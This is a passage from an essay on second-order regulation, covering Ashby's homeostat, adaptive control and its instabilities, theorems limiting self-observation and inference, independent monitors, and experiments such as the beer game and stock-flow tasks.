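Second-order regulation is older than von Foerster's distinction. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ross Ashby considered an automatic pilot that keeps a plane level by moving its ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot will increase any small roll until the plane crashes. Ashby wanted a machine that would stop using a rule that wasn't working.

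He called such a machine ultrastable. A fast loop corrects ordinary disturbances under a fixed rule, and a slow loop changes that rule only when one of certain essential variables crosses a set limit. The slow loop then keeps changing the rule until one keeps the variables within their limits.

Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s to test this idea. It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the centre, and this current turns their magnets. Adjustable components set the direction and strength of each incoming current. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others they swing away faster and faster.

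A stepping switch in each unit determines the settings. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four switches provide 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves from position to position, with nothing guiding it toward ones that will work, until the magnet comes back.

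In one test, Ashby used a single unit whose current acted on its own magnet. He reversed the connection, so the magnet moved away from the centre and passed its limit. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

He then tried a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. Using three units, he tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre so they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that made it stable again. When he gently lifted off the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre.

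Ashby thought living things adapt in a similar way. He quoted the biologist Herbert Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings released a cloud of carmine particles into the water, the animal at first carried on as normal, then bent to one side, briefly reversed the current that carried water to its mouth, and finally contracted into its tube. When it came out and met the particles again, it contracted without repeating the earlier steps. After many contractions it broke loose and swam away. Its rule had changed, although the stimulus was the same. But Ashby had to assume that the animal contains something like the homeostat's switches. *Stentor* also usually tries its reactions in a regular order, while the homeostat's settings are random.

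The designer of an ultrastable machine needs less knowledge than the designer of an ordinary one. Ashby wrote that stabilising an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables means correctly adjusting at least a thousand parameters, while for an ultrastable one the designer has to specify only about six factors. The machine then finds stable settings by searching. Suppose stability depends on twenty two-way switches all being right at once. Random trials would take about a million attempts on average, or 12 days at one a second. If the machine could test each switch separately and keep the right setting, it would need about 40 attempts.

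The system also has to survive its failed attempts. Ashby therefore required the slow loop to act before the essential variables reach the limits compatible with life. He wrote that a mechanic could "safely" connect an ultrastable pilot to the ailerons at random, but a plane near the ground may not have enough height to recover from even one wrong setting.

### Changing the rule or changing the goal

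In the 1970s, the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön borrowed Ashby's two loops to describe how companies learn. In single-loop learning, people correct an error by changing what they do but keep their governing values. In double-loop learning, they change the values too. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heat below 68 °F, and double-loop learning to one that could ask why it was set to 68.

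In a 1977 article, Argyris described a company that lost more than $100 million on a failed product. At least five people there had known it was a failure six years before the company stopped making it, but that information hadn't reached the people who could act on it. Staff who fixed problems in manufacturing and marketing were doing single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would have meant asking whether to make the product at all.

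By this definition, the homeostat does only single-loop learning even though it has two loops, because its switches change the connections between the magnets but never the 45-degree limits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* makes the same distinction when it calls the machine's structural changes adaptive relative to its essential values, which one may interpret as its goal. Wang and colleagues describe ultrastability differently. They have the slow loop change the "viability region", the range the essential variables must stay within.

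The difference matters because a regulator that can move its own limits can succeed by loosening them. A thermostat that fails to hold a room within one degree of 20 could widen the range to ten degrees. That might be sensible if nobody needs such a steady temperature. But the regulator then needs a standard for judging its limits, and the homeostat doesn't provide one.

In adaptive control, engineers usually keep the goal fixed. They developed the method from the 1950s, partly for aircraft that handle differently at different speeds and altitudes. In a common design, a reference model specifies how the aircraft should respond to the pilot. The fast loop moves the control surfaces, while a slow loop compares the aircraft's actual response with the model's and adjusts the fast loop's gains. Unlike the homeostat, the slow loop uses the difference between the two responses to set the direction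 of each change.

A heater of unknown strength illustrates the method. Each hour the room needs r degrees of heat. The controller asks the heater for θr degrees, where θ is an adjustable gain, and the heater delivers only half of what the controller asks for. The error e is the heat delivered minus the heat needed, and the slow loop updates the gain by

θ(next) = θ − 0.5re

If r = 1 and θ starts at 1, the heater delivers half a degree too little, so θ rises to 1.25. It then rises to about 1.44 and 1.58, and continues towards 2, the value at which the heater delivers the right amount of heat. The controller compensates for the weak heater even though nobody measured its strength.

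### Mick Ashby's three regulators

Mick Ashby distinguishes his regulators by what they model. The simple regulator, R1, has five parts, including a purpose, an observer and a model of the regulated system. R2 contains R1 and adds a model of the regulator itself, along with an observer that supplies data for that model. R3 contains R2 and adds a model of acceptable conduct.

Mick Ashby's main example of R2 is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the US central bank's interest rate and generally meets about every six weeks. The committee needs models of the economy, but it also needs to know how long it must wait until its next scheduled chance to change the rate. If it decided to wait six months instead of six weeks, that should affect the rate it chose today. Ashby argues that the length of the wait belongs in a model of the committee, because the committee controls its schedule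 but can only predict the economy.

A regulator's schedule can change which rule works. In the draughty room from the internal model principle, half of any deviation fades each hour, and a proportional controller with a gain of 1 brings the temperature to a steady value if it acts hourly. If it acts every two hours and holds the heater's output constant in between, each correction lasts too long. A room that starts 2 degrees below its steady temperature is 2.5 degrees above it two hours later, and the swings keep growing by a quarter each time. The controller needs a lower gain because it acts less often.

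Mick Ashby admits that a designer could put this information into the model of the regulated system. He prefers to keep the two separate, partly because someone might reuse the regulator for a different system. That is good engineering advice, but it doesn't prove that an effective regulator needs two models.

R2 also differs from the slow loop in Ross Ashby's homeostat. The homeostat changes its rule without a model of itself, while the committee can use its schedule as an input to a fixed rule. Having a self-model is therefore separate from being able to change one's own rule.

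R3 checks each action before R2 carries it out. It uses the model of the regulated system to predict the outcome, compares that prediction with the model of acceptable conduct, and vetoes the action if the outcome is unacceptable. Inaction can count as an action, so R3 can also veto doing nothing. Mick Ashby defines "ethical" as acceptable in the culture where the regulator operates, and says his ethical regulator amounts to a strictly law-abiding one. A veto removes possible responses, so it may prevent harm but can't help the regulator counter a disturbance for which it had no suitable response.

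### The formula for a second-order regulator

Wang and colleagues write second-order regulation as

R′: H → K(R)

R is an ordinary regulator, and H is the history of its performance, such as its actions and scores. K(R) is the set of control laws, or rules, that R could use. R′ takes H as input and selects a rule from K(R).

The homeostat fits this formula. Its history is whether a magnet has passed 45 degrees, and its available rules are the 390,625 combinations of settings. The adaptive heater also fits, since it uses past errors to select a gain.

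Wang and colleagues present the formula as an account of von Foerster's second-order cybernetics. The subtitle of his 1974 volume *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, which begins "the Control of Control", gives this reading some support. But when von Foerster explained the distinction between first-order and second-order cybernetics in 1979, he asked about the properties of observers and about an observer's right to state his own purpose. The formula contains neither an observer nor a purpose. It is a general description of adaptive control. Attributing it to von Foerster doesn't make it wrong, but the arguments for and against his epistemology have no bearing on whether it works.

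The formula also doesn't specify difficult parts of the design, such as how R′ judges a history, how many rules it can choose from, or how quickly it should switch. Both good and disastrous adaptive controllers therefore satisfy it.

### Whether a second regulator lifts the limit

R and R′ together form one larger regulator. *Design for a Brain* makes this point about the homeostat. An observer who tracks only the four magnets sees their pattern of behaviour change whenever a switch moves, but the magnets and switches together are eight variables that follow one permanent set of rules. In that eight-variable description, Ashby found "no essential difference" between an ultrastable system and an ordinary stable one.

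Ashby (1947) argued that a system appears to reorganise itself spontaneously if one of its variables can only jump between two values, as the conductivity of a switch does. Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as one that acts as a first-order regulator for one type of disturbance and reorganises itself to cope with another. He notes that other descriptions are possible, depending on the timescale and on which quantities the observer treats as variables and which as parameters.

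Ashby's law therefore applies to the two regulators together. In the six-hour clock game, a regulator with six readings and six responses has 6⁶ = 46,656 possible rules. A second regulator that can choose any of these rules still has only six responses available in each round. If the first regulator has only three responses, the second can't add a fourth by changing the rule.

The second regulator can help when something changes slowly. Suppose someone occasionally reverses the clock's wiring, so that the regulator's response moves the hand backwards instead of forwards. The old rule now works only when the disturbance, d, is 0 or 3, because moving six hours either way brings the hand back to where it started. The second regulator can switch to the opposite rule as soon as a round fails. If the wiring reverses every 100 rounds, the pair loses only one round per reversal.

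| Responses | Rule | Success if the wiring stays the same | If it reverses every 100 rounds | If it is random each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | One fixed rule | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| All six | Switches after a failure | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| 0, 2 and 4 | One fixed rule | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 0, 2 and 4 | Switches after a failure when d is even | 50% | 49% | 33% |

Switching rules is useless if the wiring is random, because past failures carry no information about the next round. Switching also can't raise the success rate above 50% when the regulator has only three responses. With three responses, no rule succeeds when d is odd, so the second regulator has to ignore those failures.

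An engineer could build the switching pair as a single device with one bit of memory for the current rule. Dividing the device in two may make it easier to design and repair but would not change its performance. A second regulator removes the limit imposed by a fixed rule, but it can use only the responses and information that the pair already has.

### An agent that repeats a failing action

Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim for second-order regulation, that environmental feedback can't correct failures of reasoning such as repeating the same action. Suppose an AI agent trying to fix a program edits a line, runs a test and sees the test fail. It then makes the same edit twenty more times, with the same result.

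The agent has received feedback about the failure twenty times. That feedback contains the evidence it needs, but its ability to use the evidence depends on its memory. Wang and colleagues define a first-order agent as one that selects actions based solely on the state of the environment. If such an agent always does the same thing in the same state, and the failed edit leaves the program unchanged, it will repeat that edit forever, so their claim is correct for an agent of this kind.

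However, a small change is enough to break the loop. The agent could count its failures and try something else after two. Even choosing edits at random would eventually work, taking ten attempts on average if each has a one-in-ten chance of success. Neither method requires a separate regulator that examines the agent's reasoning.

An agent's record of its own actions isn't enough to show whether its repetition is useful. A thermostat that keeps its heater on all night may be right to do so, and an agent that checks every minute whether a long download has finished is behaving sensibly. A monitor that looked only for repetition would interrupt both. It also needs to track the results of those actions in the environment.

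Wang and colleagues propose a design for programming agents that uses such results. If the list of broken requirements doesn't get shorter over several checks, a slow loop reformulates the goal or asks a person for help. They use the term "feedback blindness" for a closely related failure, in which an agent detects that a test has failed but continues with its old plan. They propose to correct it by making the agent respond to the test result.

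The paper's two other examples of reasoning failures also give its argument mixed support. The first is an agent whose confidence doesn't match its results, which nobody could detect without the results. The second, an agent that drifts away from its task, supports the argument better, because every test might pass while the agent builds the wrong program. Noticing that requires a comparison with the original instructions, or a complaint from the person who gave them.

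An agent thus often needs feedback from the environment to correct a failure of reasoning, but it also needs a rule that responds to that feedback. A failure that doesn't show up in the feedback, like that of the thermostat with the faulty sensor, is much harder to correct.

### When adaptation makes control worse

The slow loop is itself a feedback loop, so it can become unstable. The rule for the adaptive heater works when the room needs 1 degree of heat an hour. If the room needs 4 degrees an hour, the same rule takes θ from 1 to 5 and then to −7, and the errors keep growing.

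Around 1980, several groups of control theorists proved that certain adaptive controllers remain stable. Their proofs assumed, among other things, that the designer knew an upper limit on the number of variables needed to describe the controlled system's motion. Between 1982 and 1985, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein published work on what happens when this assumption is slightly wrong.

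In their best-known example, the designer models the controlled system as one that responds to a change over about a second, but leaves out a much faster lag that the real system also has. In control engineering notation, the model is 2/(s + 1), and the real system is this multiplied by 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

Although the extra lag dies away in a fraction of a second, omitting it matters when the gain is high. Suppose a controller with a fixed gain k pushes back in proportion to the output. In the designer's model, the loop is stable for every positive k. With the extra lag, it is stable only if 229 + 458k is less than 31 × 259, so k must be below about 17.

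An adaptive controller can cross that threshold by itself. Rohrs and colleagues found that a steady oscillation in the measured output, a constant offset, or commands that oscillated at certain frequencies could make the slow loop raise the gain without limit. The rising gain excited the fast dynamics missing from the model, and the system became unstable.

A simpler version of this failure can occur in the draughty room. Suppose a slow loop raises the proportional controller's gain by 0.1 each day that the room is more than 1 degree off target. At a gain of 1, the error is 2 degrees. At 1.4, it is still about 1.6, so the slow loop keeps raising the gain. At 1.5, the controller overcorrects and the temperature no longer settles, and at 1.6 the temperature swings grow by 10% an hour. These swings also take the room off target, so the slow loop raises the gain again. Its rule relies on a higher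 gain reducing the error, which is true only below 1.5.

Without the slow loop, this room would have stayed 2 degrees too cold but stable. A homeostat would probably have done better than the gain-raising loop, because it would have switched away from the unstable setting once the swings passed its limits.

Wang and colleagues recognise a related danger, that an agent may damage its existing abilities by changing its own strategy. They would allow a change only after sustained evidence that ordinary corrections aren't enough. This would keep an agent from overreacting to one bad result, but it wouldn't prevent instability in the draughty room. The error there is sustained, so a slow loop that waited a week before each change would still reach the same unstable gain, only later.

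Work on adaptive control continued after Rohrs and colleagues published their examples. Karl Johan Åström analysed the examples in 1983 and traced much of the trouble to commands that vary too little for the controller to find the right gains. Engineers also introduced rules that stop adaptation when the error is small, pull the gains back towards a starting value or cap them. A cap of 1.4 would keep the room stable, but choosing that cap requires someone to know that a gain of 1.5 is dangerous.

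### The dispute over a third order

If one regulator can regulate another, the question arises whether a third order is needed. When an interviewer suggested going on to third-order cybernetics, von Foerster replied that she could, but that "it would not create anything new". In his view, second-order concepts already apply to themselves, so someone who reflects on her reflections can reflect on that too without needing a new kind of concept.

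Glanville also concluded, by a different route, that two orders are enough, because an observer is either included in the account or left out of it. Suppose someone describes a second-order system, which already includes an observer. If she describes it from outside, she might claim to have created a third order. Glanville answered that her own observing is first-order, whatever she is observing, so the third order collapses into the first. If she includes herself in the description, she creates a fourth order, which collapses into the second.

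Robert Vallée proposed adding a third order, for acting, to the first order of observed systems and the second order of observing systems. Glanville asked what would happen to this scheme if observing is a kind of action, and what would stop someone from adding a fourth and fifth order.

Mick Ashby calls von Foerster's claim "demonstrably false" because a model of acceptable conduct is neither a model of the regulated system nor a model of the regulator. R3 therefore doesn't reduce to R1 or R2. He also argues that because only some self-modelling regulators are bound by ethical rules, there must be a third-order theory for those that are.

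He is right that R3 adds something, but this doesn't refute von Foerster or Glanville, because they counted ways of observing and he counts kinds of model. His argument for a third-order theory is weaker, because engineers already design controllers with constraints without needing another order of cybernetics. A controller can also have part of R3 without R2. For example, a heater with a cut-out that switches it off at 30 °C has a simple rule about acceptable outcomes but no model of itself.

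If orders are levels of control, nothing in principle limits their number. A designer can add a regulator that adjusts how fast R′ changes R, and another to adjust that one. But Mick Ashby stops at three. He wants AI systems to be unable to modify their own models of acceptable conduct, which would have to come from an authorised human authority. He considers whether the lawmakers and designers who supply these models make up a fourth order, and rejects the idea partly because they don't regulate the lower levels in real time. But the central-bank committee in his own example acts only about every six weeks, so slowness alone can't disqualify lawmakers and designers. A legislature that amends a law after reviewing how people have behaved under it chooses new rules based on a record of performance, as R′ does.

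## How far a regulator can model itself

The self-model in Mick Ashby's R2 can be very small. His central-bank committee, for example, only has to represent its own schedule. A regulator that had to find its own faults would need to represent much more of itself, because a fault can occur in any part, including the one that holds the self-model.

### Counting states

A device can't keep a complete record of its own state in one of its parts. The thermostat that Elshatlawy and colleagues describe has two internal states, ON and OFF. If an engineer adds a one-bit log to record which state the thermostat is in, the device has four states, because the log also has two, but the log can distinguish only two. A second log that recorded all four would need two bits, and the device would then have 16 states.

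If the log has M states and the rest of the device has K, the whole device has M × K states, which is more than M unless K = 1. A device that used all N of its states to record its own state would have none left for running the heater.

The argument assumes that every combination of thermostat and log states can occur. While the first log works, it always agrees with the thermostat, so only two of the four combinations occur, and the log's reading shows which one. But if the log sticks at "on", it reads the same whether the thermostat is on or off, so it is no longer a complete record.

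### Programs that contain their own description

A full description of a thing can seem impossible to fit inside that thing, because the description would also have to describe itself. In 1899 the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. The map would have to show itself, and that smaller map would have to show a still smaller one, without end.

This regress arises because a map works by resemblance, with a mark for each thing it shows. A description can instead contain instructions for producing itself, as this sentence does:

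> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out the whole sentence exactly. The quoted words are both the instruction and the text to quote, so they don't need to contain another copy of themselves. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

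The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. Let Q be any computable procedure that takes a program's text and an input. Then there is a program e such that, for every input y,

e(y) = Q(e, y)

The program e behaves as if its own text were part of its input. It could count its own characters, search its text for a known bug, or compute what it would do if the room were at 5 degrees.

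A program that has its own text may still be unable to answer some questions about itself. Suppose a program obtains its own text, runs it to find out whether it will print "yes" or "no", and then prints the opposite. It will never print anything, because each copy has to run another copy first.

A program's text stays fixed while its state changes as it runs. A thermostat with enough memory could store a complete description of its own design, but the description wouldn't show that the sensor got stuck this morning. If the design contained a wrong rule, the thermostat could detect the error by comparing the description with a correct standard, if it had one.

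### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random.

The idea of the proof is that an observer's result has to appear in the observer's own state. If two states of the whole system differ only in something outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both, so it gets the same result. The theorem therefore assumes that at least one such pair exists. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that this is obvious in the classical case because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independently variable quantities, than the whole system.

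We can apply this to self-monitoring by treating the part of the regulator that does the checking as the observer. If a thermostat's checking circuit receives only the sensor's reading, it will be in the same state whether the sensor reads three degrees low or the room is actually three degrees cooler.

A larger memory doesn't solve this. As *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) points out, an apparatus might have enough degrees of freedom to encode everything else in the system, but nobody could tell from the apparatus alone whether its states correspond to what is outside it.

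Breuer's theorem concerns only a device's present state, which leaves some room for self-inspection. A log that was blank at noon could, by one o'clock, hold a full record of the rest of the device as it was at noon. That record wouldn't describe the device at one o'clock, when the log is no longer blank. It is often good enough for repairs, because a sensor that was stuck at noon is probably still stuck.

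The theorem's consequences for quantum physics are more controversial. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, argued that an apparatus may systematically misidentify the quantum state of itself and the system it measures. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects that an observer can examine results individually as well as statistically. This objection does not affect the classical theorem, which is the one that matters for thermostats.

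Aerts, in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a similar conclusion by a diagonal argument, assuming that an observer able to test for a property can also swap the test's "yes" and "no" results. In outline, a diagonal argument treats each state of the observer as a test that gives "yes" or "no" for whatever it is applied to. Some states may give "no" when applied to themselves. A state that tested for this property would have to give "yes" for itself if and only if it gave "no", which is impossible. Arguments of this type work even for an observer with infinitely many states, where simple counting fails.

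### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, put observation, prediction, memory and control into one framework. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* consists of two functions on U. The setup function, X, gives how someone has configured the device, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function, Y, gives the device's answer, "yes" or "no".

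The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup. This definition is lenient, since a device that answers correctly by accident still counts.

Even so, every device has a yes-or-no question that it can't be sure of answering correctly, namely "Will you answer no?" Either answer would be wrong. Wolpert also turns this into a question about the outside world. At 10 o'clock, the device is asked whether the universe will be outside a certain set of states at noon. The set contains every state that the universe could reach by noon, under the laws of physics, if the device answers "yes" at 11 o'clock. In a deterministic universe, the question amounts to asking whether the device will answer "no".

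The difficulty arises because the device's answer is part of the world that the question is about, so a faster computer wouldn't help, and neither would programming in the correct answer beforehand. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that the proof doesn't require the device to be able to refer to itself.

Wolpert argues that a prediction can allow for the effect of learning it, and cites adaptive control theory as a counterexample to some writers' conclusion that this is impossible. For example, a thermostat that predicts a room temperature of 20 degrees and acts on that prediction can be right, because its action helps make the prediction true. But no one can correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no?", because giving either answer makes that answer false.

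Wolpert acknowledges that the limits he describes often don't matter in practice, since people usually want to know particular quantities rather than every possible one. He also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device could infer it.

His framework also contains a version of the counting argument. He calls a device "self-aware" if its state specifies both the question it is answering and its answer. Suppose its state can specify ten questions, each with two possible answers. There are then twenty possible pairs of question and answer, and asking about each pair would take twenty different questions. The device's state can't specify all twenty, regardless of whether the device could answer them correctly.

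### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert showed that two devices can't infer each other if an experimenter can set up each one in any way, whatever the setup of the other. In his example, someone asks Bob, "Is Alice thinking yes?" and asks Alice, "Is Bob *not* thinking yes?" Bob is right only if his answer is the same as Alice's, and Alice is right only if her answer is the opposite of Bob's, so they can't both be right.

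If a regulator and its monitor have independent setups, one can be infallible about the other, but they can't both be. Three devices can sometimes form a ring in which each infers the next, even though the setups of any two are independent. Wolpert proves that this is impossible if all three setups can occur in every combination.

Devices that are only sometimes right are also limited. Suppose an accuracy of 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. In the simplest case, where each device has two equally likely setups and the setups are independent, Wolpert proves that the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both can reach 1/2, for example, by answering one question perfectly and guessing the other, which makes each right three-quarters of the time on average. But if Bob is always right about Alice, she can only guess about him, because his question makes his answer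 match hers half the time and contradict it the other half.

Wolpert extends these results to control, using a demanding definition. A device *controls* a quantity if someone can set it up to force the quantity to any value while also giving the correct answer about it. Since control in this sense includes inference, no device can control itself, and no two devices with independent setups can control each other.

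But regulation often requires only what Wolpert calls *semi-control*, which means that for each value of the controlled variable, the device has a setup that forces that value, whether or not its conclusion reflects this. A thermostat semi-controls a room's temperature if turning its dial to any number always brings the room to that temperature. It doesn't need to answer questions about the temperature, so the limits on inference don't stop it from setting the temperature. Those limits apply to a regulator that must also be guaranteed to infer correctly what it has done.

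### Partial self-models

None of these theorems prevents a regulator from tracking a few useful facts about itself. A thermostat could store how long its heater has been on and whether the reading has changed in that time. If the heater has been on for six hours and the reading is still exactly 17.0, either the sensor has stuck or the heater isn't warming the room. The thermostat can't tell which, but it can turn on a warning light. This check would miss a sensor that consistently reads three degrees low, because its reading would still change as the room warmed.

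A regulator can also check how well its confidence matches its results. Suppose it makes batches of a hundred predictions, each with 90% confidence, and counts how many come true. If only 70 do, it is overconfident and can lower its stated confidence. However many states the rest of the regulator has, this check needs only two 7-bit counters, one for predictions and one for successes, and a way to find out what happened. How well language models judge their own abilities also has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the theorems.

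A regulator can store the evidence of a fault and still fail to detect the fault. In Wolpert's 2017 account of knowledge, an agent can know one fact, and know that it implies another, without knowing the second. A thermostat might store six hours of identical readings but have no rule for comparing them. Similarly, an agent that repeats a failing edit may have every failed test in its memory.

### When an outside monitor does better

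Breuer's theorem doesn't rule out a person using a second thermometer to discover that the thermostat's sensor reads low, because the person isn't part of the thermostat. An outside monitor with enough states could distinguish every state of the regulator, but not every state of the larger system that contains both the regulator and the monitor.

Wolpert considers whether adding more monitors could remove the limit. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that could predict the entire future. If there is a question the demon can't answer, Laplace could build a second demon to answer it, and an overseer to choose the right demon for each question. But the demons and their overseer together form a larger device, and there is some question that device can't answer either. Wolpert also proves that for every monitor there is some self-aware device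 whose answers the monitor can't check, even if the monitor only has to succeed with one of its setups.

Adding a monitor can still be worthwhile, because the question that defeats the combined system may have nothing to do with the room's temperature. The practical benefit depends on whether the monitor misses the same faults as the regulator. The chance that both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = P(regulator misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the regulator missed)

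Suppose a regulator and its monitor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both, but if they miss exactly the same faults, 10% do, and the monitor catches nothing that the regulator misses.

A monitor that receives only the regulator's readings shares the regulator's blind spots. Giving it its own sensor may not fix this, for example if both sensors come from a batch that reads three degrees low. If the monitor checks the regulator's calculations using the same formula, it may catch an arithmetic error but will miss a mistake in the formula.

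Using different designers doesn't guarantee different blind spots. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which they ran 27 programs, written independently by students to the same specification, on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in 1,255 of those cases, far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so different people's programs failed on the same inputs.

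A monitor inside the regulator's casing can still have different blind spots from the regulator. A self-test circuit could briefly replace a thermostat's temperature sensor with a resistor of known value and check that the thermostat displays the right temperature. This would reveal a fault in the electronics that convert the sensor's signal into a reading, but not one in the sensor itself. A second sensor of a different type could reveal that fault, although a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which is wrong. With three sensors, the thermostat can go with the majority, but the majority may be wrong if two sensors share the same fault.

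A less accurate monitor can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of the regulator's. If a thermostat misses 10% of faults and a cheap thermometer independently misses 30%, the two together miss only 3%. A copy of the thermostat that misses the same faults would leave the total at 10%. However, the cheap thermometer may raise more false alarms, which someone will have to check.

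## Evidence from people controlling complex systems

The theorems about models and information don't show how much people's own models limit them in practice. Psychologists have studied this by having volunteers run simulated factories, towns and supply chains. Because the experimenters know how the simulation works, they can often compare what the volunteers did with what would have worked.

A wrong model does more damage in some tasks than in others. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, contrasts hammering a nail with ordering dinner. To drive in a nail, you check whether it sticks out, hit it if it does, and check again. This routine ignores delays, which is harmless because each blow takes effect at once. If you used the same routine in a restaurant, you would order a meal because you were hungry, then order another each time the waiter passed, ignoring the meals already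 on their way.

### The beer game

Sterman tested whether people allow for such delays in the Beer Distribution Game, a board game from MIT. Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill incoming orders from stock and order more beer, which takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case on backorder costs $1. The players aren't allowed to talk to each other. Customers order four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5 until the game stops at about week 36.

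The study covers 11 games with 44 players, including students and executives. Their teams' costs averaged $2,028, compared with $204 for simulated teams that used a simple ordering rule with the best settings Sterman could find. He found those settings by simulating the same game, so he had hindsight that the players lacked, but this seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, yet the factories' orders peaked at 32 on average.

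Sterman fitted the following rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − βL)

S is the player's stock, L is the beer ordered but not yet received, and S′ is a target. α is the fraction of any shortfall that the player orders each week, and β is the fraction of L that the player takes into account. If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The best settings were α = 1 and β = 1, but the players averaged 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β. Only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of the beer on its way. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders.

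Suppose α = 1, a player is 12 cases short, and deliveries take three weeks. If β = 0, the player orders 12 extra cases in each of the three weeks before the first 12 arrive, and ends up with 24 too many. If β = 1, the player orders the 12 extra cases only once.

Two of the factory players show the difference. One, with a β of 0, raised orders from 4 cases to 50 when the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20. The other, with a β of about 1, raised orders by less than their own distributor did, even though that distributor ordered as many as 50 cases a week.

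Players kept a record of their own orders, so they could have worked out roughly how much was on its way. Their ordering rule left this information out, just as a frog doesn't use what its eye detects about motionless food. Inconsistency in following the rule explains little of the cost. When Sterman replaced the players with rules fitted to their own orders and applied consistently, costs fell by only about 5%.

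After the game, most players blamed the customers. Asked to sketch customer demand, they typically drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases, and many said that better forecasts would have helped. The players had caused the swings themselves, but they saw their own customers' orders rising and falling. The self-monitoring reading describes this sort of failure, in which a regulator looks for the fault in its surroundings.

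Better information doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2006, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue reported that orders still became more variable further up the chain when players of the game knew the range of customer demand and how likely each level was. Showing everyone's stock levels reduced this effect but didn't remove it. In a 2014 paper with Elena Katok and Sterman, they found that orders remained unstable even when demand was constant and every player knew it.

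Sterman doubted that real managers forget what they have ordered. He suggested that in industries such as commercial construction, each firm may know its own projects but not its competitors', so the industry overbuilds. In that case, the firms lack information that a better rule for using their own records wouldn't supply.

### Judging how a stock accumulates

The beer game has several players, delays and feedback loops, so people might fail simply because there is too much to follow. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) used a task with almost none of this complexity. They gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. The store was fullest at minute 13, because more people entered than left until then and more left than entered afterwards.

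Nearly all the students could say when the most people entered (96%) and when the most left (95%). Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose minute 8, when the number of people inside was rising fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as the flows that change it.

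They then varied the task with other groups of students. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly without and with each change.

| Change | Students' university | When was the store fullest? | When was it emptiest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph covers 12 minutes instead of 30 | MIT | 44% → 52% | 31% → 41% |
| Bars instead of lines | MIT | 52% → 69% | 41% → 55% |
| Table of numbers instead of a line graph | MIT | 52% → 54% | 41% → 45% |
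| Water in a bathtub instead of people in a store | Carnegie Mellon | 22% → 23% | 17% → 31% |
| Permission to leave early once all answers are right | George Mason | 19% → 16% | 22% → 13% |
| A simpler exercise first | George Mason | 8% → 27% | 16% → 38% |

None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, and Cronin and colleagues concluded that the error is fundamental. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the bathtub group had only 13 people and the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit. Bar graphs and the simpler exercise were each associated with gains of 14 to 22 percentage points, which would matter if they held up in larger groups.

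In the simpler exercise, ten people entered an empty store each minute and five left, and the students had to write down how many were inside after each minute. Nearly half got this wrong, most of them by writing 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. None of those who failed went on to identify when the store in the main task was fullest, compared with 53% of those who succeeded.

Performance improved slowly with feedback. The experimenter told 32 students which of their answers were wrong and let them try again. By the second attempt, 28% had found when the store was fullest, and by the sixth, 81% had. The rest did not find it in the hour allowed. Some of the improvement may have come from students eliminating wrong answers rather than from understanding.

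*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that graphs with coordinate axes may hide what people understand. People did poorly with a table too, which suggests that graphs are not the whole problem. But reading a row of numbers for each minute is also an unusual way to think about a shop, so people might still do better with other formats.

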